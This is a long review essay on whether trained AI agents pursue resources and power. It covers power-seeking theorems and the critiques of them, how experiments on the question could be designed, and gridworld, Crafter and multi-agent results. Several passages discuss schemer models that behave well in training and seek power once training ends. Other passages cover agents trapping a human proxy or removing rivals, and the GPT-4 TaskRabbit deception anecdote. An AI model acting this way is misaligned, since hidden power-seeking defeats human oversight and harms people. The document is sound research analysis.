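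How shutdown is rewarded also matters. In the graph from the section on optimal agents, the dead end gave its reward at every step forever. If shutdown did the same here, the swap could fail for any room that takes longer to reach than shutdown, because the delay would lower the return from going there.

The largest assumption is that training gives the agent a goal and picks it uniformly at random from the compatible set. CoinRun is evidence against the random choice. If the rewards for unfamiliar screens were a random rearrangement, the agent would have had no particular reason to run to the end of the level. It ran there because it had carried over a simple but wrong pattern from its training.

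Krakovna and Kramar list most of these assumptions and ask for work on relaxing them. Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would be about avoiding shutdown in a new situation, and it does not address resources.

### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

In his thesis, finished in May 2022, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. People connected such predictions to reinforcement learning partly by assuming that trained agents would make reward their main goal. Two months after finishing the thesis, Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that they probably won't.

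Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot might later work out what the button does. He sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because its training never strengthened decisions made for the sake of button presses.

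A natural objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it, such as reaching a goal that happens to be red.

Some algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest return, but the proofs depend on conditions such as exploring every option. Turner notes that any real AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

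In the crafting game, an agent rewarded for pickaxes might learn to chop whenever it stands beside a tree, without representing its return. The theorems about optimal policies would then be a poor guide to its behaviour. But it wouldn't necessarily gather less, because a habit of chopping could leave it with too little wood or too much, depending on where the agent was used.

Turner still accepted instrumental convergence and used it in his argument. An agent that cares about putting trash away has a reason not to turn itself into one that cares about the button, because it would then put away less trash. He thought similar reasoning would apply to most goals an agent might learn. He rejected the assumption that the learned goal is the reward function.

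In 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods. This leaves out agents that plan with a model, such as MuZero. A commenter on Turner's later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, pointed out that the search in AlphaGo-style agents maximizes reward directly. Turner replied that he would call such an agent reward-driven if most of its optimization came from the search, but that AlphaZero was still extremely good without search.

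A more hostile reviewer in the same discussion argued that designers build reinforcement learning algorithms to maximize reward, so the theory remains a sensible guide even if the agents fall short of that maximum. On this view, if an agent would be dangerous under the best assumptions about learning, we shouldn't expect errors in learning to make it safe while leaving it highly capable. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats Turner's essay as reassurance. But the theorems still don't predict what trained agents will do, because an agent may fall short of the best policy in many different ways.

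Turner has since said he wasted thousands of hours on the power-seeking theorems, and he now describes both papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about the utility functions an agent might hold internally. He also still worries about people deliberately turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects.

### Counting functions

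*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think this reasoning fails for neural networks. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they respond to Joe Carlsmith's argument that training might produce schemers, which are models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. On this argument, there seem to be more possible schemers than well-behaved models, because a schemer could have almost any goal while a well-behaved model needs fairly specific ones.

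Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, so a function could fit all the examples and still give any answer to the rest. Almost all such functions are useless at addition. By this reasoning, the network should memorize its examples and fail on everything else, but in practice networks trained this way generalize to new problems.

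Some networks do well on their training examples and badly on others. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers to do this. On new examples, these classifiers were right less than 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their parameters were often close to those of a network found by ordinary training, which was right 98.5% of the time. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step, reached a good solution even though many bad ones existed.

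Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is vulnerable to this objection because it gives equal weight to every way of assigning rewards to unfamiliar states. That is like giving equal weight to every possible answer to the addition problems outside the training set. The retargetability theorem is safer in that it doesn't require training to choose among networks at random, since it concerns the effect of changing an input to training. But we can't use it to predict what training will produce from the reward function that engineers actually use.

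Belrose and Pope also question the idea that an agent has a separate "goal slot" whose contents could change while its other abilities stayed the same. They think networks learn collections of habits that people then describe as goals. One of their examples is a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Searching through more plans might produce a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They see little reason to expect a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because such a plan wouldn't best match the features the classifier learned to associate with safe plans.

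Defenders of counting arguments replied that they had meant to count parameter settings, not functions. A function is more likely to emerge from training if many settings of a network's parameters produce it, and far more settings might produce a simple rule for addition than produce any particular list of memorized answers. Turner objected that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to count this way. Another critic of Belrose and Pope noted that researchers had spent years finding methods that prevent memorization, and nobody has shown that they have found similar methods for scheming.

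The addition example shows that knowing what most possible functions do helps very little in predicting which one gradient descent will find. It doesn't show that harmful goals are unlikely, as Turner, who makes the same criticism, also says. CoinRun shows that a network can generalize smoothly and still learn the wrong thing.

The debate was mainly about language models that had received only light reinforcement learning. One commenter asked Turner about systems trained for a very long time on tasks that reward results, until they can pursue outcomes in many different situations. Turner agreed that such training could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it, though he didn't think disaster would necessarily follow. This concern doesn't depend on a counting argument, because such training can reinforce resource gathering directly.

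### From useful to catastrophic

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how several theorems bear on existential risk, including those in the retargetability paper and in Krakovna and Kramar's paper. His criticism rests on his distinction, mentioned earlier, between what is useful to an agent, what it will pursue and how far it will go.

More resources can be useful to an agent without being worth taking. In an invented example, an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task worth 10 points. Taking a neighbour's tools would raise the chance to 95%, and taking everything in the world would raise it to 100%. The tools would therefore add only 1.5 points to the agent's expected score, and taking everything would add only 2. If the agent's goals count the theft as a loss of more than 1.5 points, it leaves the tools alone. It takes everything only if it counts the harm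 to everyone else as a loss of less than 2 points.

Thorstad calls this sort of error catastrophic underweighting. He also describes rapid swamping, in which an agent values some achievable goal so highly that the goal outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. For example, if an agent earned a point for every unit of resources, without limit, a penalty of a million points for disempowering humanity wouldn't stop it once it could take more than a million units.

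Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have somewhat wrong goals. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly disempower anyone. An argument that ordinary misalignment leads to catastrophe has to explain why the errors would be so large. Thorstad finds existing examples unconvincing because they mostly involve very simple systems, and he expects broader training to make such errors rarer.

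As evidence, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This shows that the model could recognize the problem when asked, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do while pursuing a long task. Turner made the related point in his thesis that an AI may know what people want and still not act on it.

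The best answer to Thorstad relies on how agents are trained, not on the theorems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A policy with such goals could behave as people wanted while it expected them to penalize bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would strengthen those goals, and it might seek power more openly once it detected that training was over.

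If that is right, the argument that agents will pursue resources because they are useful doesn't depend on goals being chosen at random. The gathering task showed that training can also reinforce gathering without any hidden goal. Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank is that he cares about other people, but a trained agent would have a similar reason not to harm others only if its training gave it one. In the invented example, an agent whose training never penalized theft might give no weight to the neighbour's loss.

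This answer gives much stronger evidence that agents will gather resources than it does about how far they will go. Reinforcement favours gathering resources only to the extent that it increases reward during training. The idea that a policy would wait for a better opportunity requires further assumptions about its goals and what it knows about its situation. Tarsney's proof about agents with a chance at nearly absolute power is a partial reason to expect more extreme behaviour.

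## What would an experiment have to show?

Experiments have to settle how many resources a trained agent will gather, because theorems can't. People disagree about which results would count, and a small prize offered on an internet forum revealed some of these disagreements.

### A prize for an example

*instrumental convergence bounty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offered $100 for an example of instrumental convergence that was surprising, natural and reproducible. "Natural" meant that nobody had set out to demonstrate the idea, which excluded small worlds built for that purpose. The post also rejected the strategy game Civilization IV, because taking over the world is the intended way to win. A better example would be an AI that took over the world to duplicate a strawberry.

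One commenter thought surprise should count against an example, because a theory should pass the ordinary cases first. By that standard, any agent that learns to collect gold in a strategy game would count as an example. The commenter was asking whether agents gather resources at all, while the poster wanted to see an agent gather far more than its task seemed to need. Someone else guessed that two StarCraft programs rewarded for collecting resources would fight over the map, but such a reward makes resources a terminal goal rather than a means to another goal.

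A user called Hastings won the prize for altering the chess engine Stockfish so that it valued advancing its king. When it searched only a few moves ahead, it pushed the king forward at once. When it searched further, it mostly attacked the opponent first, which made the advance safer. This looks like a useful strategy for an unusual goal, but the experiment involves one reward function and an engine that plans with hand-written scores instead of learning. Hastings had also left checkmate with an infinite value. A deeper search finds more checkmates, so the engine may have attacked mainly to reach checkmate, not to make the king's advance safer. A commenter suggested removing that value, and Hastings agreed that this should be the next step.

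### The basic test

The crafting game can illustrate a fuller test. The world stays the same throughout, with ten steps, one tree, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a deduction of 0.01 points for each log, so that surplus wood is never free. Only the rest of the reward function changes, and it never mentions wood:

| What earns points | Most logs the best policy holds |
|---|---|
| Ten points for the first fishing rod | 2 |
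| Ten points for the first pickaxe | 3 |
| Ten points for the first ladder | 4 |
| One point for each step of rest | 0 |
| One point for each step of rest, and seven for the first ladder | 4 |

Moving the ten points from one tool to another changes only which tool earns the reward. In a larger world, experimenters would draw many reward functions using a rule they had set in advance.

Experimenters can compute the best policy by working backwards. They find the best action in every state with one step left, use those answers to find the best action with two steps left, and so on. In a game too large to solve this way, they can only compare agents with the best policy they know. If an agent holds more than that policy and also earns a higher return, the comparison policy wasn't the best, and the agent isn't hoarding.

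The experimenters then train new agents on each reward function by Q-learning, policy gradients, evolution strategies and planning, and record each agent's return and largest stock. Agents that hold about two, three, four or no logs, as the task requires, are gathering what the best policy would. If they collect four logs whatever the reward, they have learned to stock up even when the task doesn't require it. An agent that does this before making a fishing rod earns a return of about 6.5 instead of 8.1.

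Every method has settings, such as step size, that can change the result. Experimenters should choose them by return alone, before looking at how much the agents accumulate, or they may end up picking the settings that produce the behaviour they hoped to find. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) covers both sensitivity to settings and experimenter bias.

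Some agents should also train on random rewards, which arrive whatever the agent does. Unlike shuffled rewards, which still define a task, random rewards give the agent nothing to learn. If agents gather resources under random rewards too, the cause must be the training procedure or whatever the agent could do before training. Random rewards can change how language models behave. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. In one case it covers, random rewards raised a model's score on a set of maths problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and other model families gained little or got worse. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of the same model ended up different after training on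 identical answers and identical random rewards. The control therefore has to start from the same model as the main experiment.

### How many runs?

A random seed fixes the chance events in a training run, such as the agent's exploratory moves. Two seeds can produce very different agents, particularly here, because an agent may or may not discover gathering. If half of the pickaxe agents hold six logs and the other half hold none, the average is three, which matches the best policy even though no agent behaves that way.

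Small numbers of runs have misled researchers. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward functions with three runs each. Results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards, and under one reward the measured effect changed sign between runs. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark environments, the first three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 contradicted them.

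Ranking algorithms reliably can take hundreds or thousands of runs, each with a different random seed, according to *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarks. Comparing agents with a computed best policy should take fewer, because the best policy doesn't vary from run to run. But a small number of runs can easily miss rare hoarding. If one run in 20 produces a hoarder, five runs will produce none 77% of the time, and experimenters need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

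Standard summaries can hide rare hoarders as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging. This mean makes comparisons between algorithms more stable, but with 20 runs it would discard the five largest stocks, so experimenters should publish the stock from every run.

### Controls

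An agent may collect logs only because it tends to pick things up. To check this, experimenters can add a second kind of tree whose logs are just as easy to chop but can't be used to make anything. The agent has to encounter these logs during training so it can learn they are useless. If it then collects both kinds equally, it is not collecting logs to make things with them.

Animal studies offer a precedent. In *Captive chimpanzee foraging in a social setting*, chimpanzees that could exchange tokens for food handed over an average of 68.3 tokens per session but only 2.8 other objects, which earned them nothing. The birds in *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* sometimes passed other objects through the wire mesh when they had no tokens at hand. The researchers concluded that the birds had probably not attached a specific value to the tokens.

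Raising the penalty for gathering tests whether an agent responds to it. In the earlier task, where each seed had a 0.8 chance of sprouting and one success was enough, the best policy gathers one seed at a penalty of 0.5 points per seed, two at 0.1, three at 0.01 and five at 0.001. Agents trained separately at each penalty should gather roughly these numbers. An agent that gathers five every time is indifferent to the penalty or has failed to learn about it. Behaviour analysts use a similar method with people, raising the amount of work required to earn a token to measure how well it motivates them, and *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities* reviews 31 experiments of this general kind.

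Changing the horizon tests whether gathering depends on how much the agent values later reward, as the options model and the conjecture by Turner and colleagues both suggest. If gathering takes ten steps, agents that gather because it brings more reward later should do so under far fewer reward functions at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.99. But changing γ also changes how the agent learns, and Krueger and colleagues found that some agents invested even with γ set to 0, so it is worth changing the length of the episode too. A pickaxe takes four steps to make, so the best policy in a three-step episode never chops.

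In the last control, the experimenter makes the resource useless and checks whether the agent still gathers it. Gathering wood during training doesn't show whether the agent wants it for its own sake or only for its uses. The Alignment Forum's article *instrumental convergence* compares assuming the former to concluding that everyone on a plane must enjoy buying tickets.

Psychologists test rats in a similar way. They train a rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it is full, and then see whether it keeps pressing when no food comes. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that a rat pressing to get food should stop, while one pressing from habit should continue. Rats tended to stop after moderate training and to continue after extensive training.

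*The LoCA Regret* (2020) adapts this idea to reinforcement learning. In a simplified version described in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), one endpoint gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The first reward then falls to 1, and the agent has to discover this without being told. The follow-up paper, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), tests whether an agent that has seen the change only from near the first endpoint then heads for the second from everywhere.

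In the crafting game, experimenters would start a trained agent with three logs and let it learn that a pickaxe no longer earns points. Without this stage, the agent would have no evidence that wood had become useless. The experimenters would then turn learning off and start the agent with an empty pack. If it has learned to treat wood as a means to a pickaxe, and can combine that with the pickaxe's loss of value, it will stop chopping. But a basic Q-learning agent will probably keep chopping, because its value estimate for chopping with an empty pack hasn't changed.

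So an agent that continues may have either a habit or a terminal goal. To tell which, experimenters can stop the tree from producing logs and leave logs on the ground, which the agent already knows how to pick up. An agent with a habit of chopping would stay at the tree, whereas one that values wood for its own sake would go to the logs.

### Reading the results

| Claim | Results that would support it | Results that would undermine it |
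|---|---|---|
| Resources are useful for most rewards | Computed best policies gather under most of the rewards drawn, and gain a good deal by it | Best policies gather under few rewards, or gain almost nothing |
| Training teaches agents to gather | Agents trained by several methods gather where the best policy does, and gather less when the price rises or the horizon shrinks | Agents earn a high return without gathering, or gather just as much under random rewards |
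| Agents hoard | Agents hold more than any best policy would, and their return falls as a result | Stocks match a best policy, or the surplus disappears once it has a small price |

Agents that earn a low return and never gather may have failed to learn the task. Agents that earn a high return without gathering, in a task where the best policy gathers, are much stronger evidence against the claim about training. For example, one reward function gives one point for each step of rest and seven for the first ladder. The best policy chops four logs, makes the ladder and then rests, for a return of about 7.0. An agent that only rests earns about 6.5, or 93% of that. If most agents learned only to rest, whatever the training method, the best policy would still gather, but it would be a poor predictor of what capable agents learn to do.

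### Common faults

The pickaxe task can't produce that negative result, because an agent can't score any points without wood. Many games have this problem. When designers build a world around an inventory, almost every goal requires materials, so collecting them shows little more than that the agent has learned the game. The crafting game itself is biased in this way, since three of its five actions use wood. It can test whether agents learn to gather and whether they hoard, but a fair test of how useful resources are needs worlds whose designers weren't thinking about resources.

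Some experiments reward agents directly for collecting resources. One task in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an agent ten points for each piece of gold, gem or sword it collects. This is a reasonable way to study fairness, but the agent's collecting isn't evidence of instrumental goals. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), agents gather materials when they are rewarded for empowerment, a measure of how much their choices can influence their future. That isn't evidence of instrumental goals either.

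The link is harder to spot when the reward function is learned. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function rewarded promising positions as well as success, so the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. It was collecting its reward there, though an observer might call this an obsession with a means.

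Studies of language models often score what a model writes instead of what it does. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) use a benchmark of 76 tasks in which a second model judges whether each answer contains reasoning about, for example, avoiding shutdown or hacking computers. They point out that a positive score doesn't show that the model has a corresponding goal. Two judge models gave the same verdict on only 69% of answers on average.

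A language model that takes resources may also be continuing a familiar story about ambitious machines. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a check for a similar problem in psychiatry. Before running an experiment, researchers ask language models from other developers to predict the result from the text the tested model will see. If the predictions are right, the experiment can't distinguish a real change in the tested model from a continuation of the text. Researchers could use the same check before an experiment in which they tell a model it is short of money and offer it a way to take some. Better still, they could give the model an account it can actually spend from and count what it takes.

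Researchers can also mislead by reporting only the most striking episodes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but her trainers hadn't worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace recorded everything another chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting it without realizing.

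Summerfield and colleagues use the widely repeated story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind as their AI example of an anecdote. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model. They accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk but want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions. For resource gathering, that means counting the runs in which the agent took nothing extra.

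## What have games and simulated worlds shown?

Several research groups have run parts of the test described in the last section. They have worked out which situations help an agent under many different rewards, rewarded agents for keeping control over their future, made agents compete for limited resources, and penalized agents for what they use.

### Positions that suit many rewards

In a series of three posts in 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many reward functions. They used very small worlds, where a computer can find the best policy exactly, so the results can't be due to an agent failing to learn.

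Their simplest worlds are grids with a single agent, which can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Each reward function gives every cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The computer finds the best policy for each reward function and then calculates every cell's POWER.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.01, the agent considers almost nothing beyond its next step. At a dead end it can stay or step out, and the better of two random rewards averages 2/3. In a corridor it has three choices, and the best reward averages 3/4. At a three-way junction it has four, and the average is 4/5. So in the maze that Harris and Suo tested, all the junctions had about the same POWER, wherever they were.

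At γ = 0.99, the agent loses little reward by walking to a distant cell and staying there, so its position in the whole maze matters more. The bottom right corner is at least ten steps from one junction, while every cell is within seven steps of another, more central junction. As γ rises, the highest values of POWER concentrate in a few central cells.

This concentration is easy to overrate, because it shows which cells rank highest, not how much an agent gains by reaching them. Moves in the maze are reversible, so by Turner and colleagues' result, the POWER of neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Starting from any of the maze's 31 cells, an extremely patient agent would average close to 0.97, the expected best of 31 random rewards.

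A central position is a resource in that it gives the agent better options later, but an agent can't accumulate central positions as it can logs. The calculations support the claim that some resources are useful for most rewards. They don't test whether training would lead an agent to the centre, because the computer finds each policy exactly.

### Why agents with unrelated goals compete

Harris and Suo then added a second agent. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI, though both are simple programs. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of its reward functions while the AI agent moves at random. Harris and Suo then fix the human agent's policies, and the AI agent learns the best response to each. This order reflects the assumption that an AI would learn much faster than a person.

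The two agents had the same POWER in every state if they always shared a reward function. When their reward functions were unrelated, states that were good for one tended to be bad for the other, and in a grid of nine cells the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5. In one set of tests on this grid, the correlation in POWER rose to zero when the correlation between the agents' rewards was about 0.2.

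A footnote by Harris and Suo helps explain why this happened even though the agents could pass through each other and neither could take anything. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards.

A one-step version shows the effect. Suppose the human has two possible moves. If the AI can only stand still, each move leads to one known reward, and the better reward is 0.67 on average. If the AI also has two moves, each of the human's moves leads to one of two rewards, and the human can't control which. The human can only pick the move with the better average, which yields 0.62 on average. The human therefore does worse when the AI has more options, even though the AI is indifferent to the human's rewards. The AI doesn't have this problem, because it learned against a fixed policy and knows what the human will do. In the experiments,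 the AI's POWER hardly depended on the human's position.

If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither agent's POWER would have depended on the other's position, and the correlation would have been zero. Much of the competition therefore comes from the choice of how to assign rewards, not from a contest over a scarce resource. That choice may be realistic, since people care what others around them are doing.

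The third post, *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, comes closer to such a contest. It uses the 31-cell maze and compares agents that can share a cell with agents that can't. All the agents have unrelated rewards:

| Correlation between the agents' POWER | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

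When agents can't share a cell, short-sighted ones compete slightly less, because standing next to each other blocks a move for both and so both benefit from keeping apart. Far-sighted agents compete more, because the AI can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in that corridor and the AI is two steps from being able to block the exit. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared rather abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they didn't publish the data.

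The AI values being able to block the human, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Standing at the mouth of the corridor also limits the AI's own moves, and Harris told a commenter that the AI would rather keep its options open. The result agrees with the conjecture that patient agents tend to gain at the expense of others, but it comes from a single maze with a convenient corridor.

Harris and Suo called their results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", but in the last post they wrote that their conclusions rested on "anecdotal examples rather than" a systematic investigation. Both descriptions seem fair if the thesis is only about which states are useful.

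In reply to the same commenter, Harris predicted that an agent with a fixed goal would first gather POWER and then use it up. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks might both begin by building computers, but each would later turn everything into its own product, leaving itself few other options. He suggested testing this by plotting an agent's POWER at each step of its path, but didn't report doing so.

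### Empowerment as the reward

Empowerment, the measure of how much an agent's choices can influence its future, is related to POWER but needs no reward functions to average over. *Scaling Empowered Agents*, published in October 2026, defines the empowerment of a state s as

E(s) = the maximum, over sets of skills, of I(Z; S₊ | s)

A skill is a complete policy that the agent can follow from s. Suppose the agent picks a skill Z at random from the set, and an observer later sees the state S₊ that it has reached. (The moment of observation is random, with earlier moments more likely.) The mutual information I is the amount, in bits, that this state reveals about which skill the agent picked:

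I = average of log₂ [p(z | s, s₊) / p(z)]

Here p(z) is the chance of picking skill z, and p(z | s, s₊) is the chance that the agent picked z, given where the agent started and ended. If all the skills lead to the same place, the observer learns nothing and the empowerment is zero. If each leads with certainty to a different place, the empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of places.

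In the crafting game with one step left, an agent with no logs can end up with one log or none, so it has two possible outcomes, or one bit of empowerment. With four logs it can chop another, make any of the three tools or rest, which gives five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. A fifth log doesn't increase its empowerment, because the agent still has only five possible outcomes. An agent rewarded at every step for this one-step empowerment would collect four logs and then keep them, since making a tool would use them up.

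Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical in a large world, so the researchers train two policies together. The first learns skills and earns more reward when a classifier can tell from the resulting states which skill it was using. The average value of these skills from a state estimates that state's empowerment. The second policy uses this estimate as its reward, so it learns to reach states from which many different skills would work.

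The researchers tested this in a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which players gather materials, make tools, eat, drink and fight. For the first 100 steps of each episode, the agent tried to reach states of high empowerment, and for the next 900 it carried out a randomly chosen skill. It got no reward for any of the game's 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe.

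After a billion steps of training, the agent typically unlocked seven or eight achievements per episode. The best earlier method that used no outside reward unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. In one episode, the agent gathered wood, built a crafting table and made a sword during the first 100 steps. From that state, it made a pickaxe, collected stone, built a furnace or defeated an enemy, depending on which skill it used. Early in training, agents learned to surround themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear.

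Part of this result follows from how the researchers defined the reward. In Crafter they measured empowerment only over the 12 items in the agent's inventory, which gave the agent an obvious reason to collect materials. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent rewarded for controlling these might learn to lower its own health. The reward may also partly explain the shelter, which may look like stronger evidence because it isn't part of the inventory. Placing plants and tables uses up materials, so the agent may have learned to place them partly because that changes the inventory.

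The researchers' other tasks show how much this choice matters. An ant-like robot could walk around a simulated arena and kick a ball. When the researchers measured empowerment over all 42 features of the scene, including the robot's joints and position, the robot went to the middle of the arena. When they measured it only over the ball's position, the robot went to the ball. The agent goes wherever it has the most control over the features the researchers chose to measure, rather than seeking a general kind of power regardless of the reward.

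They also compared the Crafter agent with one rewarded only for staying alive, which learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. If training led agents to gather materials and make tools under any reward, this agent should have learned to do so too. Its failure is evidence against the strongest form of the claim, though perhaps only weak evidence, because the best policy for staying alive in Crafter may not need many tools. Nobody computed that policy.

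### What the comparisons show

The researchers compared their method with two earlier ones for maximizing empowerment, VIM and LatentGCE, but only on the robot tasks. VIM left the robot standing almost still. With LatentGCE, the robot sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where the robot had less control over it. So an agent rewarded for keeping its options open can still fail to do so if its training method doesn't work well enough.

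Changes to their own method also made a large difference. When they trained the two policies separately, the robot no longer reached the middle of the arena, and a robotic gripper no longer reliably reached the blocks it was supposed to control. A more flexible classifier made training less stable, because it could tell skills apart by tiny differences that didn't matter.

Exploration seems to account for much of the progress in Crafter, which complicates the main result. The method starts with a simplified reward that encourages exploration, then gradually adds a correction so that the final values estimate empowerment. In one comparison, agents trained with the correction from the start learned far fewer achievements. Those trained without it unlocked more than nine, the most of any version, but by the end of training their reward no longer estimated empowerment. The number of achievements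 is therefore not a reliable measure of how strongly an agent seeks empowerment.

The agents also show a pattern like the one Harris predicted. Their estimated empowerment rises while they gather materials and falls as they use them. But the researchers set when each episode switches from one policy to the other. Testing Harris's prediction properly would require giving an agent an ordinary goal and seeing whether it switches by itself.

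### Sharing a supply of apples

The Crafter agent faces enemies, but none compete with it for materials. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied agents that share a supply that can run out. The agents move around a grid and get a reward for each apple they pick. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. If the agents pick every apple in an area, none grow back there until the next episode.

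Each agent learned independently with DQN, a form of Q-learning. A single agent on a small map learned to pick apples at a rate the supply could sustain. In a group on a larger map, the agents were clumsy for about the first 900 episodes, and the apples remained plentiful. As the agents got better at finding apples, however, they began to strip the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had been moving at random.

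A simple example shows why. Suppose an apple left alone will soon become two. An agent on its own does better to wait. But if there is a 60% chance that someone else will strip the patch first, waiting yields only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 apples on average, so the agent does better to pick the apple now. In the earlier model of a growing stock, a risk of theft likewise made a patient agent spend everything at once. Rivals can therefore make agents take more now and leave less of a stock for later.

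The agents' total harvest fell, but they weren't hoarding. Once the others are picking apples quickly, each agent may do best by picking quickly too. Because the agents get reward directly for apples, picking them is a terminal goal and not evidence of instrumental convergence.

The game's evidence about instrumental goals comes from a beam that agents can fire to remove another player for 25 steps. Firing it earns them nothing directly. At first they learned not to use it, since it wasted time. Once apples became scarce, they learned to remove their competitors. With fewer agents picking at once, the supply recovered, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

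In a further experiment, only one of 12 agents could use the beam. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, and it collected more apples than they did while moving less. The reward function did not reward holding territory, so the agent learned to control a resource because doing so helped it collect more apples. Perolat and colleagues made this possible by giving one agent a weapon, and they tested only one reward and one learning algorithm.

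### Boxes and ramps

In the best-known example of this kind, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders get 1 point at each step if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. Both teams can move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents lose points for straying too far from the play area, but no reward depends on touching an object.

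The agents learned by playing against copies of themselves, using PPO, a policy gradient method. At first, the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The hiders soon responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their shelter.

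The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders then also learned to lock the boxes they weren't using.

The hide-and-seek experiment is much better evidence that training can teach agents to control resources. The hiders took control of boxes and ramps only because doing so helped them stay hidden. Both teams learned to use objects even though their rewards were exactly opposite. However, this is only a small variation in reward, because both rewards depend on whether the seekers can see the hiders.

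Locking boxes that the hiders didn't need for their shelter was part of their defence, because any unlocked box could help a seeker get in. An observer might call this hoarding, but nobody has computed the best policy for this game, so it isn't known whether the hiders ever locked more boxes than they needed to. If anything, they often locked too few, because teams of one or two didn't have time to lock every box.

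The game also let the hiders prepare without giving up any reward, which is unusual. For the first 96 of the 240 steps in each episode, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned or lost points. The hiders could move boxes during this time, though they still had to choose how to use it.

Even with these advantages, the result depended on the details of training. When each update used a batch of 16,000 or 8,000 experiences instead of the usual 64,000, training never converged. When Baker and colleagues varied the starting layout less, fewer of the stages appeared, and agents sometimes learned simpler strategies. So the same reward in almost the same world can produce agents that control every object or agents that use hardly any.

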